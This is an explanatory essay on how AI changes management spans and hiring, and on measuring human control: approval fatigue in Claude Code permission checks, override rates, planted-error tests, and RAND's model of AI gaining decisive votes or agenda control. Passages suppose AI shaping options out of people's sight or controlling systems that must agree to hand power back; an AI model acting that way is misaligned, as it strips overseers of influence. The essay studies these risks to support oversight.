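Removing a whole layer of management is a drastic step. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) calculates the number of front-line posts by multiplying together the spans at each level of management. Three levels of managers with ten direct reports each can supervise 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 front-line staff. With two levels, managers would need an average of nearly 32 direct reports each to supervise the same number.

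### Why AI could widen spans or narrow them

The economist Luis Garicano set out a theory of *knowledge hierarchies* in 2000. Front-line staff learn to solve common problems and pass the rare ones up to someone who knows more. The company then doesn't have to teach everyone everything, but answering questions takes up managers' time, which limits how many people each manager can supervise.

Harter, in *Span of Control*, an article for the polling company Gallup, reports that the median American manager spends 40% of the time on individual work, which leaves 24 hours of a 40-hour week for managing. Suppose each employee takes three of those hours, two for answering questions and one for decisions that only the manager can make. The manager can then supervise eight people. If an AI assistant answers half the questions, each employee takes two hours and the manager can supervise twelve. If it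 answers all of them, the decisions still take an hour per employee, so the manager can supervise at most 24.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, puts this limit into a formula:

c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

Here c is the share of a manager's time that each direct report takes, c₀ is that share before AI, K is the amount of AI and γ is how strongly it cuts routine supervision. The floor, f, is the part of c that AI can't remove. At a newspaper, for example, AI could write the short everyday items, but an editor would still decide whether to publish a disputed article. The span, or number of direct reports per manager, is 1/c, so it can't exceed 1/f. Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes the floors and hasn't measured them in real companies.

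The span narrows if AI does the juniors' work instead. Suppose AI takes over the routine work of three of the eight reports. That work seldom required the manager's help, so she still gets as many hard cases as before. The remaining five reports now bring her the same 24 hours of problems, nearly five hours each, which leaves her no time for a sixth.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends Garicano's theory to AI that sometimes makes confident mistakes, which only someone who knows the subject can catch. In its model, AI either does or assists the work of either front-line staff or experts. In all four cases, the span of control first narrows and later widens. Even AI that answers staff questions can narrow it at first, because the company responds by hiring less knowledgeable people, who need more help.

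The table applies the two simple examples to 1,000 front-line staff and their immediate managers.

| Situation | Front-line staff | Their managers | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 125 | 8 |
| AI answers half the staff's questions | 1,000 | 83 | 12 |
| AI does three-eighths of the staff's work | 625 | 125 | 5 |

The wider span comes with a loss of 42 posts and the narrower one with a loss of 375. Anyone who looks only for flatter organisations would notice the smaller loss and might mistake the larger one for growing bureaucracy. If Xu and colleagues are right, a company could also return to its original span years later with far fewer people at every level.

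### What has happened to spans

Three American sources measure managers' spans, meaning the number of people each manager supervises, and their results differ. Gallup asks about spans in surveys. *The Manager Mass Exodus* (Terrazas, 2025) analyses reporting lines at clients of Gusto, a payroll company for small businesses. ADP Research's *Are teams getting bigger?* (2025) does the same for larger employers.

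| Source | Who is covered | Period | Average per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US managers | 2024 to 2025 | 10.9 to 12.1 reports |
| Gusto | 8,500 firms with 2 to 500 staff | January 2019 to September 2024 | About 3 to nearly 6 non-managers |
| ADP Research, all industries | Over 300,000 people, at firms with at least 250 staff | January 2019 to May 2025 | 7.4 to about 7.2 reports |
| ADP Research, technology firms | Part of the same sample | January 2019 to May 2025 | 6.6 to 5.3 reports |

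Gallup's average team size has risen by nearly 50% since 2013, but the median has stayed at five to six. Harter links the latest rise largely to a two-percentage-point increase in the share of teams with 25 or more people. For that shift alone to raise the average by 1.2, those teams would each have had to gain about 60 people. Growth of that size seems more likely in a warehouse or call centre than in an office that has started using AI to answer questions.

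Gusto's figures show a large rise in the number of non-managers per manager, but the pattern does not fit an AI explanation. The rise was largest in fields such as transport, warehousing, education and health. In information and professional services, where AI can do much more of the work, the number rose by less than one over five years. Terrazas points instead to labour costs, which rose 17% between mid-2021 and the end of 2024, and to high interest rates.

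Gusto's economists also give different accounts of the cuts. In Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025), Nich Tremper said that much of the flattening in small companies came from not replacing managers who left. Terrazas finds that manager hiring in late 2024 was 40% below its January 2022 level, compared with 11% for other staff, but attributes most of the change in the ratio to layoffs of managers. If Terrazas is right, this part of the change should be easier to see in layoff records than in gradual declines in team size.

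Teams in ADP's technology firms have shrunk, as they might if AI were replacing junior staff, but they were already shrinking during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. Since May 2023, software teams in these firms have grown by 6.5% while other teams have kept shrinking. If AI coding tools were removing juniors fast enough to reduce the number of people each manager oversees, software teams should have shrunk first. However, their growth amounts to less than half a person per team, and it disappeared for several months during that period.

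Job adverts for middle managers were about 42% lower in late 2025 than at their peak in April 2022, according to Revelio Labs data cited by Quartz. Any other starting month would give a smaller fall. Adverts for the jobs most exposed to AI peaked at about the same time. Fewer adverts for managers make companies flatter only if adverts for the people they supervise fall by less.

In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, about 41% of employees said their employer had trimmed management layers in the past year, according to *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026). Since the median span of control hasn't changed, most of these employers probably removed some managers from a layer but kept the layer.

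Companies may cut more middle managers. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders and found that 38% expect fewer middle managers as companies adopt AI, while only 4% expect cuts among top executives (Tilo (2026), in *How is AI disrupting leadership roles?*). But managers in the New York Fed's surveys overestimated how soon AI would lead to layoffs, and these leaders may also be expecting cuts too soon.

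### Flattening before generative AI

Companies were losing layers of hierarchy years before ChatGPT. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) used online résumés to estimate the number of layers at each of more than 3,100 listed American firms. They ranked jobs by how employees moved between them. If people often move from one job to another within a firm and seldom move back, the second job probably ranks higher. The average firm had ten layers, and hierarchies became flatter between 2016 and 2023.

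One study found that firms cut management layers after adopting AI. Its data end in 2023, so most of that AI must have been older than today's language models. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* also studied an earlier generation of AI. It found that firms investing in AI became flatter and their share of junior staff rose. The Copilot study found that junior hiring fell, so the earlier pattern is a poor guide to what generative AI will do.

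Software other than AI can also flatten a company. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that firms hired fewer managers per non-manager after adopting tools for coordinating projects. Competition also matters, since Ewens and Giroud found flatter hierarchies at firms whose products faced greater threats from rivals.

The influence of fashion on management cuts is harder to measure. Dozens of employers, including some of the largest technology companies, announced plans in late 2024 to reduce management, but ADP Research found little change in team sizes by May 2025. ADP suggests that executives find it hard to decide which managers should go, partly because middle managers often make those decisions themselves.

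### Should AI agents appear on the organisation chart?

Nolan (2025) reports in *AI is already upending the corporate org chart* that companies such as Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey have been removing management layers, merging departments or giving routine work to AI agents. When AI does some of a team's work, an org chart that shows only people can misrepresent the manager's job. The invoice manager's span fell from twelve people to eight, but she is responsible for as many invoices as before, and software now checks a third of them.

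Banerjee and colleagues model a hierarchy in which AI agents hold positions alongside human staff. But it's hard to say how many agents a manager has. A manager with eight other direct reports has nine if the company counts its invoice system as one. If the system starts a new agent for each of the 4,000 invoices it checks in a month, she has 4,008. The company could switch between these designs without changing anybody's work.

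A span of control is informative because each additional person takes some of the manager's time. Farach warns that supervising an agent may not take up time in the same way and would need a separate test. Until that is tested, it would be better to leave agents out of the span and list beside each manager's name what work the agents do, how much of it they do and who answers for the results. Many companies would first have to decide who answers for the results, because the Conference Board found that it was often unclear who was responsible for leadership decisions about AI.

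Anthropic's figures on agent hours come close to showing how many agents each manager is responsible for, but they are totals for whole departments.

### The Unhired Index

Revenue per employee is easy to calculate for listed companies because they report revenue and headcount each year. It can rise without layoffs when a company increases its revenue without hiring. It also rises when a company removes managers for any reason. If the company with 1,000 front-line staff widens its span from five to ten and sells as much as before, revenue per employee goes up by about 12%.

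The writer Dror Poleg, in *The Unhired Index*, uses the relation between revenue and staff to estimate how many people software companies would have hired if they had kept to their old habits. For each company, he fits a line to the financial years before 2020:

log(headcount) = a + b × log(revenue)

The slope, b, measures how fast staff numbers grow with revenue. If b is 0.8, a company that doubles its revenue should have 74% more staff. If its staff has grown by only 50%, it employs 14% fewer people than the line predicts.

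In *Tech's Changing Relationship Between Employment and Growth*, Poleg then applies each company's line to its later revenue and adds up the results. The nine companies employed 978,000 people in 2025, about 185,000 (16%) fewer than the 1.16 million predicted from their earlier patterns. The gap opened in 2023 and has widened each year since.

Higher prices raise revenue without creating work. US consumer prices rose about 26% between 2019 and 2025, compared with about 11% had they kept to the pace of the 2010s. If the nine companies' prices followed the same path, their 2025 revenue would be about 13% higher than at the old pace of inflation. With a slope of 0.8, removing that excess would cut the gap from 185,000 people to under 80,000.

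Software and advertising prices may not follow consumer prices, so this shows only the possible scale. Poleg accepts that inflation explains part of the level of revenue per employee, but argues that it doesn't explain the sharp acceleration after 2022. However, inflation would have made the predicted headcount too high in 2021 and 2022, hiding some of the over-hiring in those years. The later correction of that over-hiring could then explain more of the gap than the index suggests.

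Outsourcing can distort the index because contractors don't count as employees. If the nine companies had moved 5% of the predicted jobs to outside firms, that would account for 58,000 of the missing people. The index can also understate AI's effect, because it leaves out any contractors whom AI has replaced.

**Acquisitions.** A company that buys another partway through the year counts all of the new staff at year-end but only the revenue earned since the purchase. This makes the gap look smaller, as happened in 2025 when the software company Synopsys bought Ansys. In later years, the effect depends on whether the acquired business brings in more or less revenue per employee than its buyer.

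Poleg's *Software headcount below its pre-Covid revenue scaling* predicts headcount from revenue at three companies, using five different sets of baseline years. Poleg's *How many workers would Big Tech's revenue predict?* instead fits one shared slope to five large companies from 2016 to 2021, and finds 27% fewer workers than predicted across the group.

| Company | Shortfall with its own slope, by baseline | Shortfall in 2025 with the shared slope |
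|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% to 28% | 31% |
| Alphabet | 23% to 28% | 33% |
| Meta | 24% to 41% | 37% |

Every baseline gives a shortfall, but its size is uncertain. Each baseline also extends a line well beyond the range of revenue Poleg used to fit it. Very large software companies may need fewer extra people for each extra dollar of revenue, and the method can't distinguish that from a change in how they hire.

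**Choice of companies.** Poleg tried fourteen companies and excluded five under fixed rules. Amazon's warehouses make it a different kind of business, and including it would roughly double the gap. Intuit and Autodesk had no steady earlier pattern, and ServiceNow's and Workday's recent staff numbers were too hard to extract. Stricter rules about how well the line must fit leave six companies and a gap of 136,000. None of these checks corrects for choosing companies that are leaders today, which favours firms whose revenue grew faster than expected. Hiring often lags behind such growth.

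The shortfall is therefore probably real, but 185,000 is a loose estimate of it, and the index doesn't identify AI as the cause. *Are You Unhired or Unfired?* (Poleg, 2026) reports a Financial Times analysis which found that the split between revenue and hiring is mostly limited to American technology companies and began around 2022, before most firms used generative AI. Poleg thinks companies are finally using productivity gains that cloud computing and remote work made possible years ago, and that AI was mainly the shock that made them look for those gains.

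Apple is the best evidence in Poleg's *The weakening link between revenue and hiring* that the end of the pandemic hiring boom can't explain everything. Apple barely over-hired, yet the paper puts the slope between its revenue and hiring at a record low of 0.42 over the latest eight years. But those years include 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when Apple's revenue jumped by a third with little extra hiring.

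Comparing companies in the same years avoids some of these problems, because inflation and interest rates affect them all. Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning studied nearly 2,900 start-ups and then tens of thousands of other venture-backed companies. According to Human Resources Director's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the companies built around AI had about 25% fewer workers than their peers but similar or higher valuations. But a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and investors may have paid extra for AI companies regardless of how many people they employed.

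Revenue per employee is too coarse to show changes in a single function. If the invoice company has 1,000 staff, losing four clerks raises its revenue per employee by 0.4%, and a small price rise could have the same effect. But invoices per clerk rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a month.

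## When do these signs mean that people are losing control?

Job adverts, payrolls, usage logs and AI bills can show that AI is doing more of a function's work and people are doing less. They seldom show whether people still decide how the function runs, or whether they could run it themselves again. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about the loss of human influence, so the four missing invoice clerks matter to its argument only if their absence reduced that influence.

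### Labour, decisions and the way back

When an organisation starts using AI in a function, the amount of human labour, the number of decisions people make, and people's ability to take the work back can all shrink. They often shrink together, but each can shrink alone.

The invoice company could cut jobs without people losing control. Suppose its AI system matches invoices to orders, but a clerk still decides whether to release each payment. A third of the jobs have gone, but people make as many payment decisions as before. If the remaining clerks also match a few hundred invoices by hand each month to stay in practice, the company could hire four people and return to the old arrangement.

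The coding agent Claude Code used to ask programmers for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that on most plans an automatic check now replaces these requests. The change took effect on 14 August 2026, according to Hightower (2026). The same programmers still work on the same projects but approve far fewer steps, though they can get those decisions back by changing a setting.

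Doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres kept their jobs and still made the decisions, but they may have lost some skill after the centres introduced AI that helps spot growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after it arrived. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but nobody randomised the patients, so a change in who was examined could have caused the fall. The review found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill this way.

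People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see their situation accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. People can still hold formal authority after losing both. For example, a finance director may keep the right to switch off the invoice system after the last person who could do its work has retired.

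Hiring records matter here because a company that stops hiring beginners may later have too few experts to take the work back. A theoretical model summarised by MIT describes a similar problem for a whole community. When AI gives very accurate answers, people have less reason to learn for themselves, and their shared knowledge depends on that learning. The model has a tipping point, though nobody knows whether any real profession is near one.

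### Telling help from loss of influence

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online forum post, argues that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, programmers who write all their code with AI have an adoption rate of 100%, but they may be building more of exactly what they want. The post suggests several tests and recommends combining adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews.

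One test of control is whether people can predict what the system will do. The invoice manager could guess which invoices the AI will pay or hold, then compare her guesses with the results. Half the test invoices should be ones the AI held, because if the AI pays 95% of invoices, someone who always guesses "pay" on an ordinary sample will be right about 95% of the time without understanding the system.

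People can predict an outcome without being able to control it, though. A clerk who foresees every wrong payment but can't stop any of them has little influence. The post also gives a hypothetical example of control without prediction, in which an AI hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons.

People can also report how much influence they have, but users may be satisfied even when they have given some of it away. Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. But some people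 later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

This evidence is indirect, because users give a thumbs-up to rate an answer, not their influence over it, and the problem conversations were mostly about personal matters. But it is a reason for employers to ask about particular decisions some time afterwards. Asking "When did you last change what the system was going to do?" would be more useful than asking "Do you feel in control?"

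The most concrete test is to plant errors that reviewers should reject and count how many they approve. Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Code's permission requests. According to the software site Hyrax, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automatic check caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

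In everyday use, people approve 97% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. They seem to exercise real judgement over the agent's plans but very little over each step. If so, the new default reduced human control only slightly, even though it removed many human decisions, because most of the approvals had already become a formality. Anthropic designed the test and benefits when its agents run for longer without interruption, so it would be valuable for someone else to repeat it.

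A reply to the forum post points out that planted errors mainly test for failures somebody thought of in advance, and miss the institutional reasons why oversight fails. A company may not act on a fault because it fears liability, or may respond too slowly. Suppose a clerk spots on Monday that the AI is paying one supplier twice. Her manager asks the lawyers whether reporting the fault would admit negligence, and the AI goes on paying twice until Friday. The clerk would pass a planted-error test, but the company has failed to control its payments. To catch this, a tester would have to follow each planted error until somebody fixed its cause.

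### RAND's model of who can decide

Even attentive reviewers have little influence if others can settle the matter without them. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) analyses this using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Both authors work at RAND, an American research organisation.

Moon and Boudreaux build their model on the *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle a question if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

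Suppose the invoice company has a panel of five people who approve large payments by majority vote. Any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The company then gives seats to AI systems one at a time.

| AI votes | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI only | Average human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 80% |
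| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 60% |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 40% |

The average human share falls by 20 points with each seat AI takes, but the third seat matters far more than the other two. While AI has two votes, the three people can still decide a payment by agreeing. Once it has three, the two remaining people can neither approve nor block a payment unless an AI system votes with them. The average doesn't show this difference, so a company should also count the all-human coalitions that can still decide a payment.

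If the three AI votes come from copies of one model that always agree, they amount to a single voter with a majority. Only one minimal coalition is left, and it decides every choice. Moon and Boudreaux identify this as the end state of their model. The number of coalitions isn't enough to recognise this state, because a rule that five people must all agree also produces just one minimal coalition, made up entirely of people.

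Moon and Boudreaux think people could lose collective influence in three ways. One is adding AI voters, and another is removing people. If the company cuts its panel from five people to three, every coalition is still entirely human, but a decision now takes two people instead of three.

In the remaining route, *agenda control*, AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. Suppose an AI system narrows 40 candidate suppliers to a shortlist of three, and the same panel chooses from that list. People cast all five votes, but the AI has already ruled out 37 candidates. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle route because people wouldn't know about the options the AI excluded. Counting votes won't reveal it, so the company would have to ask someone to review a sample of the rejected candidates.

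Few companies vote on routine work, but the same idea applies to signatures. If a payment needs both a clerk and a manager to sign, those two are its minimal coalition. If the AI can release anything under $1,000 alone, it is a decisive coalition by itself for those payments. A clerk who signs whatever the AI recommends would still count as a full human member, so the company also needs to know whether the clerk uses any judgement. Similarly, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to let a person override or stop them, and that a person's mere presence isn't enough. Many of these duties start in December 2027.

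Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations track the human share of decisive coalitions over time, because no single change is likely to look dangerous. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux gives three reasons why restoring it might become impossible: AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many processes would be costly and complex. The invoice company's managers can still cancel the software contract, so the loss of skills and the cost of removal are the more immediate worries there.

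### What an organisation could log

An *override rate* is the share of AI decisions that people reject or change. It depends on the quality of both the AI and the reviewers:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct decisions that they overturn.

Suppose clerks review all 4,000 invoices that an AI checks in a month and never overturn a correct decision. If the AI gets 80 wrong and the clerks catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, they override 11 decisions and let 69 errors through. If a better AI gets only 12 wrong and the clerks catch 90%, they also override 11 but let one error through. The override rate is 0.27% in both cases. Planting errors would distinguish the two cases, because it directly measures the share of errors the clerks catch.

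A high override rate can also be a bad sign. If the clerks overturned 5% of the AI's correct decisions, they would delay nearly 200 sound payments a month. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, notes that a large body of research since 1954 has found that statistical prediction can beat human judgement in some fields, so fewer human decisions can mean better ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says the aim is to step in when the AI is wrong and trust it when it works well. An employer who only told staff to override more often might get worse results without gaining any control.

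People can also intervene more as they delegate more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. According to tianpan.co's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in production*, that share rose to over 40% as users gained experience, while the rate at which they interrupted the agent rose from 5% to 9%. From the approval figures alone, experienced users would seem to have stopped supervising.

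Review time per decision is easy to log, and a clerk who approves every invoice in two seconds can't be checking them. But the average doesn't show how people divide their attention. One clerk might spend 20 seconds on each of 100 invoices, while another spends five seconds on each of 95 and five minutes on each of the other five. Both take about 33 minutes, but if those five invoices are the suspicious ones, the second clerk is probably the better reviewer. Software may also count the time an invoice stays open while the clerk makes coffee. Checking whether reviewers slow down when they reach a planted error would be more informative. Where AI produces more than anyone could read, as at Anthropic, the company also needs to record how much output nobody opened.

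The share of actions that AI starts without a request from a person seems closer to a measure of control, but it depends on what counts as an action. Suppose the clerks start 1,000 actions in a month and the AI also starts 1,000, made up of 990 payment reminders and ten changes to suppliers' bank details. The AI's share is 50%, but it drops to about 1% if the company moves the reminders to ordinary email software. The AI still changes the bank details, where a mistake could send a large payment to a thief.

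In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) weight such actions by multiplying the rate at which a system makes decisions by the decisions' average impact, the number of processes they reach, and the share that take effect without being substantively reversed from outside. Someone still has to judge the impact of each decision. But some weighting is necessary, because only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's study were irreversible, and an unweighted count would consist almost entirely of the rest.

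The last measure is how long an organisation would need before it could run a function without AI. If the invoice company's AI system failed, its eight clerks could check 1,000 invoices each a month, leaving 4,000 unchecked. If it took three months to recruit and train four more clerks, the backlog would reach 12,000 before they could start. And if clerks who were out of practice could check only 800 each, the company would need 15 clerks and would have to recruit seven instead of four.

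The company's staff list doesn't show how out of practice the clerks are. The company could test them by switching the AI off for a week, but the result may look better than it should if the week is quiet or if the clerks who remember the old method happen to be on duty. The test should measure errors as well as time, because the Polish doctors could have completed as many examinations as before while finding fewer growths. A long recovery time isn't always a worrying loss of control, since few companies could sort their junk email by hand or would want to.

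### The Gradual Disempowerment Index

Some of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* want a measure for society as a whole. David Duvenaud, one of its authors, discussed a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025, and said that others, including his co-authors Deger Turan and Jan Kulveit, were doing most of the work on it. The index is meant to turn the paper's argument into concrete questions so that experts and skilled forecasters can put probabilities on them. Duvenaud said that anyone who disagreed with the argument at the time had to write a paper or go on a podcast. The group doesn't appear to have published an index by December 2026.

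Duvenaud explained why it is hard to build an indicator that people are losing control. He had once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, since a sharp fall might mean people had withdrawn into virtual worlds and stopped meeting each other. But it could equally mean public health had improved. He thinks most of the obvious indicators are ambiguous in this way: "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". He also compared people to a turkey whose farmer feeds it every day before eventually killing it. Until then, each meal looks like evidence that the farmer is on its side.

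Even a clear indicator might not stay clear once money or power depended on it. Duvenaud gives the example of the share of GDP that goes to humans. If hybrids of people and AI won the legal right to count as human, that share could stay high while people as we know them received very little.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a separate index for a single person who takes advice from an AI. The baseline is what the person could have achieved alone at the start. The index subtracts from this what they can expect to achieve after relying on the AI, judging both by the person's original goals. If those values are 70 and 60, the index is 10. If the advice raises the second value to 80, the index is −10. The sign therefore shows whether the advice helped or harmed the person, which adoption figures can't show. Applying the index to the invoice company would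 require an estimate of how well it would have done without AI. The paper leaves for future work the case in which the AI changes what the person wants.

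## How well do the signals forecast what happens next?

Nobody has yet shown that any signal can forecast, with a known error rate, where AI will take over work next. Several signals accompany falling employment in jobs exposed to AI, but a useful forecast must come before the outcome and be more accurate than assuming existing trends will continue.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose an analyst thinks job adverts can predict which invoice teams will shrink. A testable prediction would be that if a company posts no adverts for invoice clerks for six months while its sales stay steady, a year later it will employ at least 10% fewer clerks per thousand invoices. This specifies both an outcome and a lead time. Most teams shrink at some point, so without a fixed lead time most such predictions would eventually count as correct, whether the team shrank after three months or three years.

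The analyst also needs the data as first published, since providers such as Lightcast later revise their figures, sometimes by a lot. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026) compared two extracts of the same AI hiring index from OECD.AI, a data service of the OECD. Across 208 country-year pairs, the correlation between the extracts was only 0.45, and in at least 81 cases one was positive and the other wasn't.

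Exposure scores go out of date too. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) recommends treating each score as a measurement for a particular date, because AI's capabilities keep changing. A score calculated in 2026 reflects what AI could do by then, so it can't count as a forecast of what happened in 2023.

A forecast based on these signals has to be more accurate than one that just extends the existing trend. If the number of invoice clerks has fallen by 5% a year for a decade, someone who knows nothing about AI could predict another 5% fall. The analyst must also count the companies that stopped advertising jobs but didn't shrink, which LinkUp didn't do for its four examples.

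### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose AI is absorbing 100 of 1,000 functions. A signal catches 80% of them, and also goes off for 20% of the functions where nothing is happening. It produces 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so an alarm is right 31% of the time. In general:

share of alarms that are right = p × h ÷ (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of functions being absorbed, h is the share of those that the signal flags, and f is the share of the remaining functions that it flags wrongly.

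If the analyst waits for two signals, each with these error rates and with errors independent of the other's, both will appear for 64 of the 100 absorbed functions and 36 of the other 900. When both appear, the analyst will be right 64% of the time, but will miss 36 absorbed functions instead of 20.

| Share of functions being absorbed | One signal goes off | Two independent signals go off |
|---|---|---|
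| 2% | Right 8% of the time | Right 25% of the time |
| 10% | Right 31% of the time | Right 64% of the time |
| 30% | Right 63% of the time | Right 87% of the time |

Most of the signals aren't independent, because weak sales can trigger several at once. Suppose 180 of the 900 unaffected functions are in companies with weak sales, and each signal gives a false alarm for 60% of those and 10% of the other 720. Each signal's false alarm rate is still 20% overall, but both signals now appear together in 72 unaffected functions, instead of the 36 expected if they were independent. If both still appear in 64 of the absorbed functions, then a function showing both signals has been absorbed only 47% of the time.

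A company that is short of money posts fewer job adverts and hires fewer people, so adverts and payroll records can both show a decline even when AI isn't taking over work. It would be better to combine either one with a record of how many invoices AI checks, because weak sales don't make the software check more invoices.

### Do exposure scores beat the old trend?

Occupations exposed to AI have grown more slowly than others since ChatGPT's release, but they were already growing more slowly before it. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) followed 323 groups of white-collar occupations using official US employment figures. One measure was a 2023 estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of each job GPT-4 could help with. The table compares occupations half a point apart on that scale, after allowing for how routine the work is and how much of it is producing things rather than checking them.

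| Period | How much more slowly the exposed occupation grew |
|---|---|
| 2016–19 | About 2.8 points a year |
| 2019–22 | About 1.8 points a year |
| 2022–25 | About 4.5 points a year |

Extending the 2016–19 gap forward would have predicted more than 60% of the 2022–25 gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. The increase since 2019–22 is statistically clear, but the pandemic makes those years a poor baseline. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon, 2026) also dates the start of the deterioration to before ChatGPT's release.

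Gan tested whether the share of firms using AI in each sector in 2017 predicted later changes in employment. If AI was replacing people who produce first drafts, code or calculations, occupations heavy in this work should have shrunk faster in sectors that adopted AI early. Between 2022 and 2025, these occupations did grow more slowly in those sectors. But the estimated difference for 2016–19 was about the same size, though too imprecise to be statistically clear. The effect of AI use also disappeared once Gan accounted for how much specialised software each sector used.

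Gan divided occupations by how much people use Claude for their tasks, measured from usage logs, and by how much of the work is production. Between 2022 and 2025, average employment fell by 4.6% in the occupations that were high on both and rose by 3% to 7% in the other three groups. However, the logged conversations began in December 2024, most of the way through the period, so they help locate the decline but could not have been used to predict it in 2022.

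In 2017, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared those estimates with changes in employment and wages between 2019 and 2024. Employment did worse in high-risk and moderate-risk occupations than in low-risk ones, so the ranking had some predictive value. But wages rose in all three groups, and employment grew overall in the occupations that most use Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Broady and colleagues conclude that such scores are better indicators of which occupations will be reorganised than of which will lose jobs.

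### A prediction made in advance

An April 2026 paper tested its own exposure forecast. It scored 236 occupations in five American regions on how far AI agents could complete whole workflows, adjusting for how fast each region was adopting them. The scores had almost no relationship with employment changes from May 2023 to May 2024. The rank correlation was −0.04, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that more exposed occupations always did worse. The paper predicted that the correlation would strengthen to below −0.15 in the May 2025 figures, and included a commitment to report the result either way.

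The US government published those figures on 15 May 2026, but nobody appears to have published a result for the prediction by December. The closest evidence comes from Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses in Roles Exposed to AI* (2026). Employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Customer service representatives and some types of secretaries and salespeople lost the most jobs.

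This is in the predicted direction, but it doesn't settle whether the prediction is right. The bureau chose its own list of occupations, and the figures cover the whole country. A group's total also depends mostly on its largest occupations, while a correlation weights every occupation equally. Heavy job losses among customer service representatives could lower the total even if exposure and job growth were unrelated across the other occupations.

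Even a correlation of −0.15 would be only a modest success, because the scores would account for about 2% of the variation in how occupations ranked. Gan's results suggest that exposed white-collar occupations would probably have lagged even without any new effect from AI, so the prediction should have included how much stronger than usual the correlation had to be.

The official figures are also a poor test for sudden change because each year's estimate pools three years of surveys. If the estimates were simple averages, the change from 2024 to 2025 would be one-third of the difference between the 2022 and 2025 surveys. A sudden loss in 2025 would show up at a third of its true size, mixed with changes from the two years before.

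### Can online discussion predict job changes?

People may talk about a new tool before their employers change any jobs. *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that online discussion of language models predicts employment changes one to seven months ahead.

They counted Reddit posts and news articles about uses of language models in 13 groups of occupations. They then compared the counts with job adverts on Indeed and with three measures from LinkedIn profiles: the balance between people starting and leaving jobs, how long people stay, and how long they spend between jobs. Their main method, a *Granger test*, checks whether past discussion improves a prediction that already uses the outcome's own past:

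Y(t) = a + b₁Y(t−1) + … + bₚY(t−p) + c₁X(t−1) + … + cₚX(t−p) + error

Y is the outcome, such as the number of adverts, X is the amount of discussion, and p is the number of past months in the equation. If every c is zero, discussion adds nothing to the forecast.

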